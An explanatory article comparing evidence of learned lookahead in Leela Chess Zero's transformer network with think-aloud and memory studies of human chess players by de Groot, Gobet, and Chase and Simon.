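# Lookahead in Leela Chess Zero's network compared with how human experts search and recognise patterns

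## Chess terms, Leela's network and what counts as lookahead

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0, or Leela) is an open-source chess engine built around a neural network. In tournaments, the engine runs a search program on top of the network and examines many continuations before it moves. The network can also play without search. It runs once on the position, gives every legal move a probability, and plays the most probable one. Even this way, it beats most amateurs. Strong human players can look similar from the outside, since a grandmaster often sees a good move at once and spends the rest of the thinking time checking it.

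Leela's network and a grandmaster can both choose a move quickly, but their speed doesn't show how they chose it or whether they used the same method. The grandmaster may have recognised a familiar arrangement of pieces, or may have run through a few moves too quickly to notice. The network may hold something like a huge store of arrangements and the moves that suit them, or it may work out part of what comes next. Psychologists have studied how chess players choose moves since the 1940s. Since 2024, researchers have also studied how Leela's network does it, by reading its internal values and changing them while it picks a move.

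### A puzzle of three plies

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, illustrate their experiments with a short puzzle. (Players name a square by its column, a letter from a to h, and its row, a number from 1 to 8.) White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate.

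A ply is one move by one side, so this line is three plies long. Chess players usually count White's move and Black's reply together as one move, which makes this puzzle a mate in two. The papers on Leela count plies, so their "3rd move" is the third ply, here White's second move, rook to h4. From here on, depth means the number of plies.

The principal variation of a position is the best line of play for both sides. In the puzzle it is knight to g6, pawn takes knight, rook to h4. Each ply has a source square, which the piece leaves, and a target square, where it lands. The first two plies share the target square g6, because the pawn captures the knight there.

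Knight to g6 is a sacrifice, meaning that White gives up a piece on purpose and expects to get more back. A player who looks only two plies ahead sees a lost knight, because the reason for the move appears at the third ply. Sacrifices are useful for studying lookahead because a crude rule such as "do not put a piece where a pawn can take it" would rule out the right move.

A candidate move is one that seems worth analysing at first glance. The grandmaster Alexander Kotov, who wrote about the idea, advised players to list their candidates first and then analyse them one at a time. Four to six candidates is typical. A weak player may fail the puzzle before analysing anything, by not including knight to g6 among the candidates.

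### Leela's network

Most of the experiments use one network, T82-768x15x24h, or T82. The full name means that it has 768 numbers for each square, 15 layers, and 24 attention heads in each layer. T82 is a transformer, like current language models. A language model splits text into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers, called a vector. T82 treats each of the 64 squares of the board as a token. Jenner and colleagues report that it has 109 million parameters, the numbers that training sets, while Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give about 95 million. The difference doesn't affect the argument about lookahead.

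An attention head moves information between squares. For each of the 64 squares, it computes how much information to take from every square, including itself, which gives 4,096 weights per head. T82 has 360 heads. After a layer's heads have run, a small sub-network processes each square's vector separately before the next layer begins.

Leela's older networks were convolutional, so each step passed information only between neighbouring squares. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that information about a piece on h8 then needed at least seven steps to reach a1. In a transformer, a single attention step can link any two squares. The Leela team also added a module called smolgen, which compresses the whole position into a short vector and uses it to adjust the attention weights. The distance between squares can then depend on how pieces move in that position. For a rook, d4 and h4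 are close if nothing stands between them and far apart if something does.

The input lists which piece stands on each square, from the point of view of the side to move, along with castling rights and similar details. The original T82 also receives the seven preceding positions. Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly to work without them, because their method compares a position with a slightly altered copy, which has no game history. The retrained network was as strong as the original, on their puzzles and in games against it.

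At the end of the network sits the policy head, the part that picks moves. It turns each square's final vector into two new ones, a "source" vector $u$ and a "target" vector $w$. The score of a move from square $s$ to square $t$ is the product of the two, and the head converts the scores of all legal moves into probabilities:

$$P(s \to t) = \frac{e^{\,u_s \cdot w_t}}{\sum_{\text{legal } s' \to t'} e^{\,u_{s'} \cdot w_{t'}}}$$

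The score for knight to g6 therefore depends only on the final vectors of the knight's present square and of g6. The vector at h4 does not affect it directly. If the coming rook move influences the choice, some earlier layer must have carried information about it to the knight's square or to g6. Researchers can look for this transfer of information, which is much of the reason T82 is convenient to study.

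T82 also has a value head, which estimates the probabilities that the side to move will win, draw or lose. It reads the same final vectors as the policy head. In the conference version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues report that their results also hold for the value output, and they think this is probably because the two heads share the same network body.

A forward pass is one run of a position through T82's 15 layers. It takes the same amount of computation for a king-and-pawn ending as for a complicated middlegame. A human player can think for twenty minutes about a hard position, but T82 on its own can't spend extra computation on one.

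### How a search shaped the network

The Leela team trained the policy head to imitate the results of a search. This approach comes from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which Leela is modelled. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method.

The search in question is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of positions from the current one. For every move $a$ in the tree it keeps the network's probability $P(a)$, the number of visits so far $N(a)$, and the average value $Q(a)$ of the positions it has reached through that move. Each round starts at the current position and, as Sandmann and colleagues describe Leela's version, follows at every step the move with the highest

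$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

where $c$ controls how much the search explores. When the round arrives at a new position, the network evaluates it once. The result goes back up the path into the averages, with its sign reversed at every ply, because what is good for White is bad for Black. In a real game the engine finally plays the move with the most visits.

Suppose that in the puzzle the network gives knight to g6 a probability of 5% and some quiet move 60%. After 100 rounds, 80 on the quiet move and none on the knight move, the exploration term is $0.05 \times 10 / 1 = 0.5$ times $c$ for the knight move and $0.6 \times 10 / 81 \approx 0.07$ times $c$ for the quiet one. Unless the quiet move has a much better average value, the search tries the knight move next. That round evaluates the position after knight to g6, the next one down the same branch evaluates the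 position after the pawn's capture, and a third can reach rook to h4, which is checkmate. Leela's search scores checkmate exactly, without using the network, so the value of the branch rises and later rounds choose it more often.

During training, Leela uses search to play games against itself, and the policy head learns to predict how the search divided its visits among the moves. The target for each move is its share of the visits, $\pi(a) = N(a)/\sum_b N(b)$, and training adjusts the network to reduce $-\sum_a \pi(a) \log P(a)$, which is smallest when the network's probabilities $P(a)$ equal those shares. The value head learns to predict the result of the game. If the search spent most of its visits on knight to g6, training pushes the policy head towards that move from the position alone, without search.

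According to Jenner and colleagues, the team trained T82 on searches guided by an earlier network rather than by T82 itself. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe the same procedure for later Leela networks, using a teacher network with 100 million parameters that searched 600 nodes, or positions in the tree, for each move. The student has to reproduce the outcome of that search in one forward pass. Monroe and colleagues also found that students reached virtually the same strength whether the teacher's network was convolutional or a transformer, and concluded that the teacher's strength matters far more than its type of network.

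So search shaped the network, although no search runs when the network plays alone. Training rewards the network for the right first move but does not require it to predict the third ply. The network could find that first move by associating features of the position with good moves, or by computing some of the continuation inside its layers. Training rewards both equally, so only experiments on the trained network can distinguish them.

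### Pattern recognition, lookahead and search

Pattern recognition means seeing a familiar arrangement of pieces and recalling the moves or judgements that go with it. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a network that favours knight forks (a knight attacking two pieces at once) purely because of how they look on the board. Lookahead means choosing a move using information about the moves that could follow it. Search is a kind of lookahead that generates, evaluates and compares several lines of play.

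Three players can solve the puzzle in different ways. One who has seen many knight sacrifices followed by a rook mate may play knight to g6 because the position looks right. Another may choose the move because they see the rook arriving on h4, without considering anything else. A third may follow the knight move to mate, follow a quieter move for a few plies, and prefer the knight move. All three play the same move, so we cannot tell from a high puzzle score which process a player used.

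Pattern recognition and lookahead can also overlap. A player may remember a pattern together with its continuation, recalling a sacrifice and the mate that follows as one piece of knowledge. Under the definition above, this player looks ahead without calculating.

### Four tests

Four tests, from weak to strong, separate these possibilities. They apply to people and networks alike, though the evidence differs.

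- *Representation.* While the next move is still undecided, the player or network holds information about a later one. In the puzzle, rook to h4 must be present in some form before the knight has moved. For a network, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the future move from the internal values. People can say what they are thinking.
- *Dependence.* The choice changes when that information changes. Researchers can replace a value inside the network with its counterpart from an altered position (activation patching) or set a component to zero (ablation), and then see whether knight to g6 loses probability. Nobody can do this to a grandmaster, so the human evidence is less direct.
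- *Comparison.* At least two lines are present, each with some evaluation, and the choice follows from how they compare.
- *Extension.* The player or network returns to a line and follows it further, or more widely, as thinking continues. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot called this habit progressive deepening.

Representation alone is weak evidence of lookahead, because a network could contain a trace of the rook move as a by-product of something else, without using it to select a move. Representation and dependence together count as lookahead, and adding comparison makes it search. Extension does not strictly require comparison, since a player can calculate one line deeper without considering alternatives, but it belongs at the top of the scale because it describes calculation that unfolds over time.

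The full Leela engine, with its tree search switched on, passes all four by design. It tries several moves, compares them by value, and returns to the promising branches to add new positions. Its search is also selective. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a conventional engine, and they call this arguably the more "human-like" way to search. The design does not determine whether the network alone passes any of the four.

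Two of the tests, comparison and extension, need care when applied to a forward pass. The policy head gives every legal move a probability, but pattern recognition alone could produce that ranking, so passing the comparison test also requires evidence of the continuations behind it. T82 always runs 15 layers and cannot lengthen its computation, so the nearest equivalent to extension is a line of moves that grows from one layer to the next. Failing the extension test would partly reflect how the network is built.

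Each test result also applies only to the positions tested. Jenner and colleagues chose tactically difficult puzzles and do not claim that T82 looks ahead in every position. They note that human players, too, can judge many positions without explicit lookahead.

Psychologists of expertise commonly use "intuition" for a quick judgement that rests on recognising a familiar situation, without deliberate steps that the person could report. Intuition need not meet any of the four tests, but it can involve representation and dependence, because the move may come to mind together with the mate that justifies it. Psychologists would use "calculation" for deliberately comparing lines and for returning to a line to extend it. The word "deliberate" has no clear meaning for a network, and many heads working in parallel might compare several lines without anything like a sequence of conscious steps. Even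 so, comparison is the first of the tests that helps to distinguish intuition from calculation, and Jenner and colleagues did not run it, since they followed a single line in each puzzle.

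## De Groot's think-aloud study of how strong players choose a move

Most of the evidence on whether human players compare lines, and return to a line to extend it, comes from asking them to think aloud while they choose a move. De Groot collected such reports between 1938 and 1943, when he was a psychology student at the University of Amsterdam and also played international chess. They appear in *Thought and choice in chess* (De Groot, 1965), a revised English edition of his 1946 Dutch dissertation. He wanted to describe how a player thinks between seeing a position and making a move, and had no precise hypothesis to test.

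### The players and the task

De Groot tested six grandmasters, the strongest class of player, two of whom, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, had been world champion. The others were four masters, two women's champions of the Netherlands, five strong Amsterdam club players whom he classed as experts, and five weaker club players, three of whom were psychologists. He sometimes swapped roles with one of the masters and became a subject himself, but used his own transcripts only as illustrations.

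The sessions began in the autumn of 1938, when a tournament brought several foreign grandmasters to the Netherlands. They continued in 1939 on the ships that carried players to and from a team tournament in Buenos Aires. According to Chess Life (2018), the players were glad of a break from the monotony of the voyage. One session took place at eleven in the morning in an Amsterdam hotel, another at ten at night on the Atlantic, and a third in Weymouth harbour, where the ship had stopped for a contraband inspection.

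To imitate a game, the experimenter set up a position from a real game while the player was turned away. The player then turned back and sat opposite the experimenter as if facing an opponent. The experimenter asked him to choose a move as in a tournament and added, "Please voice everything that comes into your head regardless of its correctness." If the player fell silent for long, the experimenter asked what he was thinking. Many players announced a move and then went on thinking, so the session ended only when the player made the move on the board. The experimenter wrote everything down by hand, without a tape recorder.

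### Position A

De Groot used 34 positions but gave most of them to a single player. Nineteen players saw Position A, which came from a game he had played in 1936, and later researchers have mostly used this position. In the diagram in Exeter Chess Club's *How do Chess-Players Think?*, White has the king on g1, queen on d3, rooks on c1 and f1, bishops on a2 and g5, knights on c3 and e5, and pawns on a3, b2, d4, f2, g2 and h2. Black has the king on g8, queen on b6, rooks on c8 and f8, bishops on c6 and e7, knights on d5 and f6, and pawns on a7, b7, e6, f7, g6 and h7. White is to move.

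White wins by taking the knight on d5 with the bishop from a2. Black can retake in three ways:

- If the other black knight retakes, White's knight captures on d5 and attacks the queen. Black has to capture that knight, and White's other bishop takes the bishop on e7. White has won a piece in five plies.
- If the black bishop retakes, White exchanges on f6 and then on d5 and plays a knight to d7, where it attacks the queen and a rook. White wins a rook for a knight in seven plies.
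- If the pawn on e6 retakes, Black loses nothing at once. But the knight on f6 is now stuck in front of an undefended bishop, and the pawn on d5 blocks the bishop on c6. White brings the queen to f3 and has much the better position.

The grandmasters saw this much and played the move. De Groot's full proof that White wins includes lines of fifteen and seventeen plies. But to choose correctly, a player needed to look no more than seven plies ahead and then judge, without calculating further, that the third line was good for White.

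In many of the weaker players' transcripts the winning move never comes up, so it was not among the moves they calculated. The bishop on a2 looks like a strong attacking piece, and they did not think of giving it up for a knight. According to de Groot, they mostly failed for reasons other than search depth.

### Turning transcripts into numbers

De Groot divided each transcript into stretches that each deal with one candidate move, and wrote down the order in which the moves came up. One club player's 16 minutes on Position A give this sequence: knight takes d5, three times in a row; pawn to h4; a rook move; knight takes d5 again; bishop to h6; pawn to h4 again; bishop to h6, twice. Then he played bishop to h6. (The winning capture is not on the list.)

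That makes ten starts on four different candidates, so six of the starts are returns. Three are immediate returns, where the player finishes with a move and begins the same one afresh. The other three are later returns, where he comes back to a move after considering a different one. A fresh start counted as an immediate return only if there was some sign that the player's view of the problem had changed, such as a new judgement of the position or a pause.

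Over 46 transcripts, players averaged about nine starts, four to five candidate moves and nearly four returns to earlier candidates. White has 56 legal moves in Position A. The 19 players mentioned 22 of these in total, and each considered 4.8 on average, so even the club players searched very selectively.

The coding depends on De Groot's own judgement of where each stretch began and ended, which he said was guided by his chess experience. He tried to limit this subjectivity by describing only patterns that occurred in at least five transcripts, from more than one player and more than one position. He offered the results as a source of hypotheses.

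### The phases of a decision

De Groot distinguished four phases: orientation, exploration, investigation and proof.

During orientation the player counts the pieces, forms a rough opinion of who stands better, and notices threats and possible plans. This took about three minutes on average, between a fifth and a quarter of the total thinking time. De Groot thought it took that long partly because of the experiment, since in a real game a player already knows the position when his turn comes. In exploration the player tries out moves, partly to see what can happen. In investigation he has definite expectations, calculates with a purpose and gives clearer verdicts. In the final phase he makes sure that the preferred move works and, if necessary, that the alternatives are no better.

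The proof phase depends on the position. In Position A, all but one of the 19 players ended by playing the move they had just been examining. Once a player has found a clear advantage, he has little reason to show that other moves are worse. In Position B, an endgame with no clear solution, three of the six players finished by checking other moves, finding nothing better, and going back to one they had examined earlier. The amount of explicit comparison in a transcript therefore depends on how soon the player finds a good enough move.

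De Groot used the term "transitional" for the shorter phases between periods of calculation. In these phases the player let his eyes wander over the board, summed up what he had found and looked for new ideas, and he often came up with new plans and candidate moves. Players found these phases hard to put into words, and the transcripts often show only a pause. De Groot inferred many of them from the player's tone and manner, or because the next step made no sense without one.

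### One move, examined six times

Progressive deepening is easiest to follow in the transcript of the master Nico Cortlever, who worked on Position B as Black in October 1939. Black has a rook and two bishops against two rooks, and White's pawns threaten to advance. Black can try to block them or attack the white king. Cortlever kept switching between the two plans, and he kept coming back to one move, rook to b8:

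1. While still finding his bearings, he tried rook to b8, a white rook to b1, and bishop to d5. He noticed that White's other rook could still get into his position.
2. He looked at a king move and a pawn move, then took up rook to b8 again. This time White answered with a rook to e7, which he found annoying. He dropped the move.
3. After glancing at the king move again and at a bishop move, he saw that his objection was wrong. If White's rook goes to e7, Black's rook takes a pawn. White therefore has to defend the pawn first. Cortlever followed that line to the fourth ply and didn't like it either.
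4. He started the same move again at once, tried two other ways to continue, and rejected both.
5. He turned to a bishop move, a push of the pawn to h5, and a rook move to d8, and liked none of them. Then he put the pawn push inside the line with rook to b8. The rook goes to b8, White defends, the pawn advances and White takes it, the rook moves up to b5, swings across to capture on h5, and reaches h2 near the white king. The line is nine plies long, counting one white reply that he did not name. "Maybe not so crazy," he said.
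6. He went straight through it again, asked what would happen if White refused to take the pawn, and noticed that the rook could go to b5 immediately, with the pawn push to follow.

Cortlever then checked two other moves, decided they were too passive, and played rook to b8 after fifteen minutes. De Groot answered for White and asked for another move. Cortlever took up the idea from his last visit, rook to b5, and returned to it several times too. One line he now followed was thirteen plies long and ended with a threat of mate.

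De Groot observed that Cortlever's successive examinations went deeper and took in more possibilities, so he did not think Cortlever was dithering or losing track of his analysis. Someone who had forgotten his earlier work would tend to repeat it and reach the same verdict. In his third examination, Cortlever corrects the mistake from his second. In his fifth, he uses a pawn move that he had just rejected on its own, and it works better there because the rook is ready to support it. He could hardly have found that combination by analysing each candidate thoroughly once and then dropping it.

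Later returns to a move depended more on the position than on the player; every player who saw Position B made some. De Groot found that weaker players often made none, even when they thought for a long time. One of the women's champions spent 28 minutes on Position A and considered nine different moves without going back to any she had left. He regarded this as a weakness in how she organised her thinking.

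Returning to a line was not always productive, though. In one session, de Groot himself was the subject and failed to find a winning combination he suspected was there. He made 13 later returns, while no other transcript had more than seven, and described his own state as pathological doubt. He left that transcript out of the statistics. Transcripts also cannot rule out that players sometimes return to a line because their memory of it has faded, but Cortlever's case does show that a strong player's returns can add something each time.

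Cortlever's transcript passes the comparison and extension tests. He kept several lines in mind at once, evaluated them, chose between them, and extended one over fifteen minutes. This is calculation in the full sense, at least in a hard position with no clear solution.

### Grandmasters against experts

De Groot expected masters to choose better moves than weaker players and to calculate deeper. They chose better moves, but he did not find that they calculated deeper. His main comparison is between five grandmasters and five experts on Position A. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, reprinted most of the figures and graded each chosen move from 0 (it loses) to 5 (it wins):

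| Average per player | Grandmasters (5) | Experts (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of chosen move (0–5) | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Time (minutes) | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Candidate moves | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Positions considered | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Positions per minute | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Maximum depth (plies) | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Average depth (plies) | 5.4 | 4.8 |

The grandmasters chose much better moves than the experts. If the grades are whole numbers, the averages and their small spread imply that four of the five grandmasters played the winning capture and that none of the experts did. Grandmasters also finished orienting themselves and decided sooner. The groups considered similar numbers of candidate moves and positions, and their maximum search depths were similar. A grandmaster considered about 35 positions in nearly ten minutes, while AlphaZero's search considers 80,000 a second.

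This result made the study famous. I think the data support a narrower claim than the one many psychologists drew from it, which was that grandmasters win because they see better moves, and hardly at all because they calculate more.

 On this one position, five grandmasters got far better moves out of roughly the same amount of spoken calculation as five experts.

Grandmasters and experts may still have searched to different depths. The maximum depth varied a lot within each group (the standard deviations were 2 plies for grandmasters and 3 for experts), and with five players in each, a true gap of three plies in either direction would fit the averages of 6.8 and 6.6. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that the experiment was too small to detect existing differences. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* reports that he also objected to the choice of groups. The experts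 were already far stronger than the average player, so comparing them with grandmasters may hide what separates both from ordinary players.

Gobet could compute figures for only two masters on Position A. They averaged 93 positions and a maximum depth of 13 plies, far more than the grandmasters. Two players are too few to show that masters search more than grandmasters, and one of them, Cortlever, was unusual. He examined 11 candidate moves in Position A, while nobody else in the study examined more than nine on any position.

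### What a spoken report can miss

De Groot knew that his transcripts were incomplete. Some steps in a player's thinking never reach awareness, and others pass too quickly to say aloud or come without words. Players also sometimes suppress an idea when they notice that it is wrong. Tartakower, who worked as a chess journalist, began one transcript with elegant but noncommittal remarks.

Thinking aloud also changes how players think. Most said it slowed them down, and de Groot believed it made them more systematic. Euwe felt his transcripts gave a fair picture of how he thought during a game, but Flohr found it very hard to put his thoughts into words and kept falling silent. Flohr's transcripts therefore understate his calculation more than Euwe's do, and the difference can't be measured.

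The grandmasters may not have tried very hard. Few of them concentrated on a problem for more than five to ten minutes, and Alekhine ended one session by naming the move he would play if he were short of time. He would presumably have thought longer in a game. Some of the weaker players treated the session as an examination and looked for a hidden win. Both attitudes would make the measured difference in search depth smaller than the real one.

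The gap in the evidence matters most for the first few seconds, the part of human play that most resembles a forward pass. In eight sessions de Groot stopped the player after 10 or 15 seconds and asked what he had seen, but the statistics on candidate moves and depth come from the minutes that followed.

According to *Intuition in chess*, players in studies of this type typically spend a couple of minutes on orientation before proposing a first move. A grandmaster who mentions the capture on d5 in his third minute may have seen it and the replies in his first second, but the transcript would not show whether he had.

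### Gobet's 48 Swiss players

In 1986 Fernand Gobet gave Position A to 51 Swiss players and excluded three who already knew it. The remaining 48 formed four groups of 12 by Elo rating, a measure of playing strength computed from game results. The strongest group included four International Masters, the title below grandmaster, but nobody as strong as de Groot's grandmasters. Later estimates put those grandmasters' peak ratings between 2560 and 2690. The players received a translation of the original instruction, had at most 30 minutes, and spoke into a tape recorder.

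| Average per player | Masters | Experts | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 2200–2450 | 2000–2200 | 1800–2000 | 1600–1800 |
| Quality of chosen move (0–5) | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Time (minutes) | 11.3 | 14.9 | 18.5 | 16.7 |
| Orientation (minutes) | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Candidate moves | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Positions considered | 58.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Maximum depth (plies) | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
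| Average depth (plies) | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Immediate returns | 4.9 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Later returns | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 |

Much of this agrees with de Groot's findings. In both studies, about a third of the players found the winning move. The Swiss groups did not differ reliably in the number of positions considered or in maximum depth. A Class A player searched the deepest line, 23 plies. Gobet suggests that he searched so far because he could not judge the positions along the way, and stopped only when he reached an endgame simple enough to assess.

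Unlike de Groot, Gobet found that average search depth rose with skill, by about 0.6 plies for every 200 rating points. His masters also considered fewer candidate moves than his Class A players, a difference de Groot had not found between grandmasters and experts. De Groot's grandmasters decided sooner than his experts, but Gobet's Swiss masters were faster only by a margin that chance could explain.

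All the reliable differences in the Swiss sample involve Class A or Class B players. The experts did not differ reliably from the masters on any measure, including move quality. This supports Holding's complaint about the choice of groups, because a comparison that stops at expert level misses the differences that appear among weaker players. De Groot's finding still holds for the range of players he compared, as far as groups of this size can show.

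The figures on returns need some care. De Groot thought that weaker players returned too little, yet the Swiss masters made the fewest later returns and the Class A players the most. (The averages for later returns do not differ reliably. But the largest number of times that a player came back to any one move does, and it points the same way.) The masters' returns were mostly immediate: they stayed with one move and worked through it again. I

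n Position A that makes sense, since a master who has found the capture on d5 has no reason to leave it. De Groot himself tied later returns to difficulty. His players averaged 1.4 of them in Position A and 3.8 in Position C, a tangled middlegame that nobody solved. Class A players probably jumped between moves because, for them, Position A was hard.

One Swiss expert's transcript shows how deepening can go wrong. He thought for 13 minutes, considered 52 positions and eight candidate moves, and looked up to nine plies ahead. In his sixth stretch of analysis he liked the idea of pushing a pawn to b4 and said roughly why. In his twelfth he returned to it, followed it for nine plies, and played it. Gobet graded the move 1 out of 5. The player had deepened his line just as Cortlever did, but he never considered bishop takes d5 as a first move, although the bishop captures on d5 a few plies into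 several of his lines.

Gobet used the data to test two explanations of chess skill. Search models, such as Holding's, predict that strong players consider more positions and look deeper. Pattern-recognition models predict that they consider fewer candidate moves, switch between them less often and orient themselves faster. The data matched all the predictions of the pattern models, but the search models were right only about average depth and wrong about the number of positions. He concluded that pattern recognition and search work together. A familiar pattern suggests a good move, which makes it easier to look further, and also helps the player judge the position and decide when to stop.

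This is reasonable, but the experiment did not measure pattern recognition. Gobet instead measured how much of the variation in move quality a player's rating explained. Rating alone explained 29%, and it still explained 18% after he controlled for depth and number of positions. Pattern recognition may account for much of that 18%, but so could anything else that improves with rating, such as more accurate calculation. The Swiss players had also just had a short computer lesson on positions with an isolated queen's pawn, which White has on d4 in the test position. Gobet thought the lesson was unlikely to have changed how they thought.

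### Faster search in 2011

By the 2000s some researchers argued that chess had changed so much since the 1940s that the thinking behind expert play must have changed too. *Expertise in complex decision making* (Connors, Burns and Campitelli, 2011) tested this by repeating the think-aloud procedure on two positions with six grandmasters, five International Masters, six experts and five Class A players. Its top group was stronger than Gobet's, and it included a group below expert level, which de Groot's main comparison did not.

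The grandmasters and International Masters searched faster than the experts and Class A players, and both groups searched much faster than players in the earlier studies. Stronger players also appeared to search faster in those studies. De Groot's grandmasters considered 3.6 positions a minute and his experts 2.4, while the Swiss masters considered 4.8 and the Class B players 3.4, although the Swiss difference was not reliable. Connors and colleagues still judged that their findings support de Groot's overall conclusions and fit the pattern-recognition models.

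Speed is harder to attribute to one explanation than that verdict suggests. Recognising patterns would make search faster, because a player could produce the next move of a line without working it out. But whatever makes a player faster, covering more positions in the same time is an advantage in search when the game is played with a clock. Some of the speed could also come from stronger players naming moves aloud with less effort, though de Groot found that fluency in thinking aloud did not generally depend on playing strength.

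## Chunks and the recall experiments behind the pattern-recognition theory

De Groot used a separate experiment to study the first few seconds, which his transcripts largely miss. He showed players a position from a master game they did not know, removed it after 2 to 15 seconds, and asked them to rebuild it on another board. Their score was the number of pieces they put on the right squares.

Strong and weak players differed little in how deeply they searched, but greatly in how well they recalled positions. Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, reports that de Groot's grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after viewing a position for 2 to 5 seconds, while his weakest player barely reached 50%. *A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (2009) reports that in one position of 22 pieces, Euwe placed all 22, de Groot 21, an expert 16 and an average player 9. After a few seconds,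 the strong players could also describe the position's main strategic features and often saw a reasonable move.

Chess masters' advantage in recalling positions seemed to vanish when researchers scattered the same pieces over the board at random. This suggested that masters had ordinary short-term memories, which hold only a handful of items, yet they could remember 20 or more pieces when the arrangement was not random. The psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed that masters remember groups of pieces, which they called chunks. If short-term memory holds about five chunks, each would have to contain four or five pieces.

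### Three players and a stopwatch

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, wanted to find where one chunk ends and the next begins. They tested a master, a Class A player and a beginner. The real positions came from games between advanced players, either at about White's 21st move, with 24 to 26 pieces left, or at about the 41st, with 12 to 15. They made the random positions by shuffling the pieces of real ones.

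In the memory task, a player looked at a position for five seconds and rebuilt it without a time limit. If he made mistakes, he cleared the board, looked for another five seconds and tried again. The table gives the average number of pieces each player placed correctly after the first look. The figures for random positions are those that Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, read off the 1973 graph.

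| Type of position | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlegame | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Endgame | about 8 | about 7 | about 4 |
| Random middlegame | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The master remembered twice as many pieces from middlegame positions as the Class A player and four times as many as the beginner. On random boards he was, if anything, the worst of the three. His advantage came almost entirely from the first look. With each further look he added about four pieces and the other two added five or six, but they had more pieces left to recall.

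Sixteen pieces is well short of the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's best players managed. Chase and Simon thought this was because they had included positions in the middle of an exchange, which de Groot had left out. Their master complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of such positions. So they ran a second test, with nine positions from a book of puzzles, none of them in mid-exchange. The master's score rose from 62% to 81%, the Class A player's from 34% to 49% and the beginner's from 18% to 33%.

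Since all three improved, the new positions may just have been easier. But the master's complaint fits with him recognising familiar arrangements, because a half-finished exchange leaves pieces on squares where they don't normally stay. The complaint also suggests a limit on recognition, since a player in the middle of an exchange usually has to calculate what comes next.

The master recognised four of the nine puzzle positions within a second, but he recalled them only slightly better than the other five (83% against 79%). Knowing the whole game hardly helped him, so his recall must have depended on smaller units.

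### Where a chunk ends

To find these units, Chase and Simon also gave the players a copying task. Each player rebuilt a position on the board in front of him while the original stayed in view to his left, and he could glance at it as often as he liked. Chase and Simon filmed the sessions and assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance. Players seldom took more than two seconds between placing two pieces from the same glance, but averaged about three seconds when they looked back at the original in between.

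In the memory task there were no glances to count, so Chase and Simon used the two-second limit instead. If a player placed two pieces less than two seconds apart, they counted them as one chunk, and a longer pause marked a border. For every pair of pieces placed one after the other, they recorded five possible relations:

- one piece attacks the other;
- one piece defends the other;
- they stand on neighbouring squares;
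- they have the same colour;
- they are of the same kind, such as two rooks.

The next table compares pairs from the memory task with pairs picked at random from the positions.

| Relations between the two pieces | Pause under 2 s | Pause over 2 s | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 26% | 32% |
| Same colour only | 9% | 22% | 26% |
| Defence, neighbouring, same colour | 20% | 19% | 5% |
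| Neighbouring, same colour, same kind (mostly pawns side by side) | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| Defence, neighbouring, same colour, same kind (mostly pawn chains) | 18% | 3% | 2% |

Pieces that players place in quick succession tend to share several relations, while the next piece after a long pause is close to a random choice. The exception is a piece that defends its neighbour, which is equally common after short and long pauses. Chase and Simon thought that players used pieces already on the board as reminders of the next group.

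The copying task gave nearly the same pattern. Across all combinations of relations, the frequencies for pairs of pieces placed within one glance correlate at 0.89 with those for pairs separated by short pauses in the recall task. The frequencies for pairs on either side of a glance correlate at 0.91 with those for pairs separated by long pauses. One measure is based on where a player looks and the other on how quickly he remembers, so their agreement is good evidence that the two-second border is real.

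All three players grouped pieces by the five relations in much the same way. Even the beginner grouped them by defence, closeness and colour. The players found the same kinds of group in random positions, although few occur there by chance. The master's groups were larger. His first chunk in a middlegame averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner.

The master also recalled more chunks, 7.7 per position against 5.7 and 5.3 for the weaker players. Chase and Simon had not expected this, because players with the same short-term memory should recall about the same number. They suggested that the master may organise his chunks into larger structures, or that he filled gaps with sensible guesses. De Groot had found that a player who guesses by putting down the average position from master games gets more than 44% of the pieces right.

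The master's chunks were mostly standard formations. Chase and Simon found 77 chunks in 14 positions, and 47 contained a pawn chain. Other common types were pieces still on the back row, connected rooks, and a castled king in its usual shelter behind pawns. Two pieces seldom formed a chunk because one attacked the other, unless they were on neighbouring squares. However, pieces of one colour that converged on the enemy king often formed a chunk. In 11 of the 18 strong attacks in these positions, the master recalled at least two of the attackers together, but rarely the piece under attack with them.

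### From a pattern to a move

In a longer paper of 1973, *The mind's eye in chess*, Chase and Simon proposed a link between remembering positions and playing well. They suggested that each familiar chunk in long-term memory works as the "if" part of a rule whose "then" part is an action, such as a likely move, so that recognising the chunk calls up the move without any need to work it out.

In Position A, for example, White's pawn on d4 is isolated, meaning White has no pawn on either neighbouring column to defend it. Experienced players know that a knight belongs on the square directly in front of such a pawn, and Black has one there, on d5. A player who recognises the pawn formation can find this square without trying every knight move.

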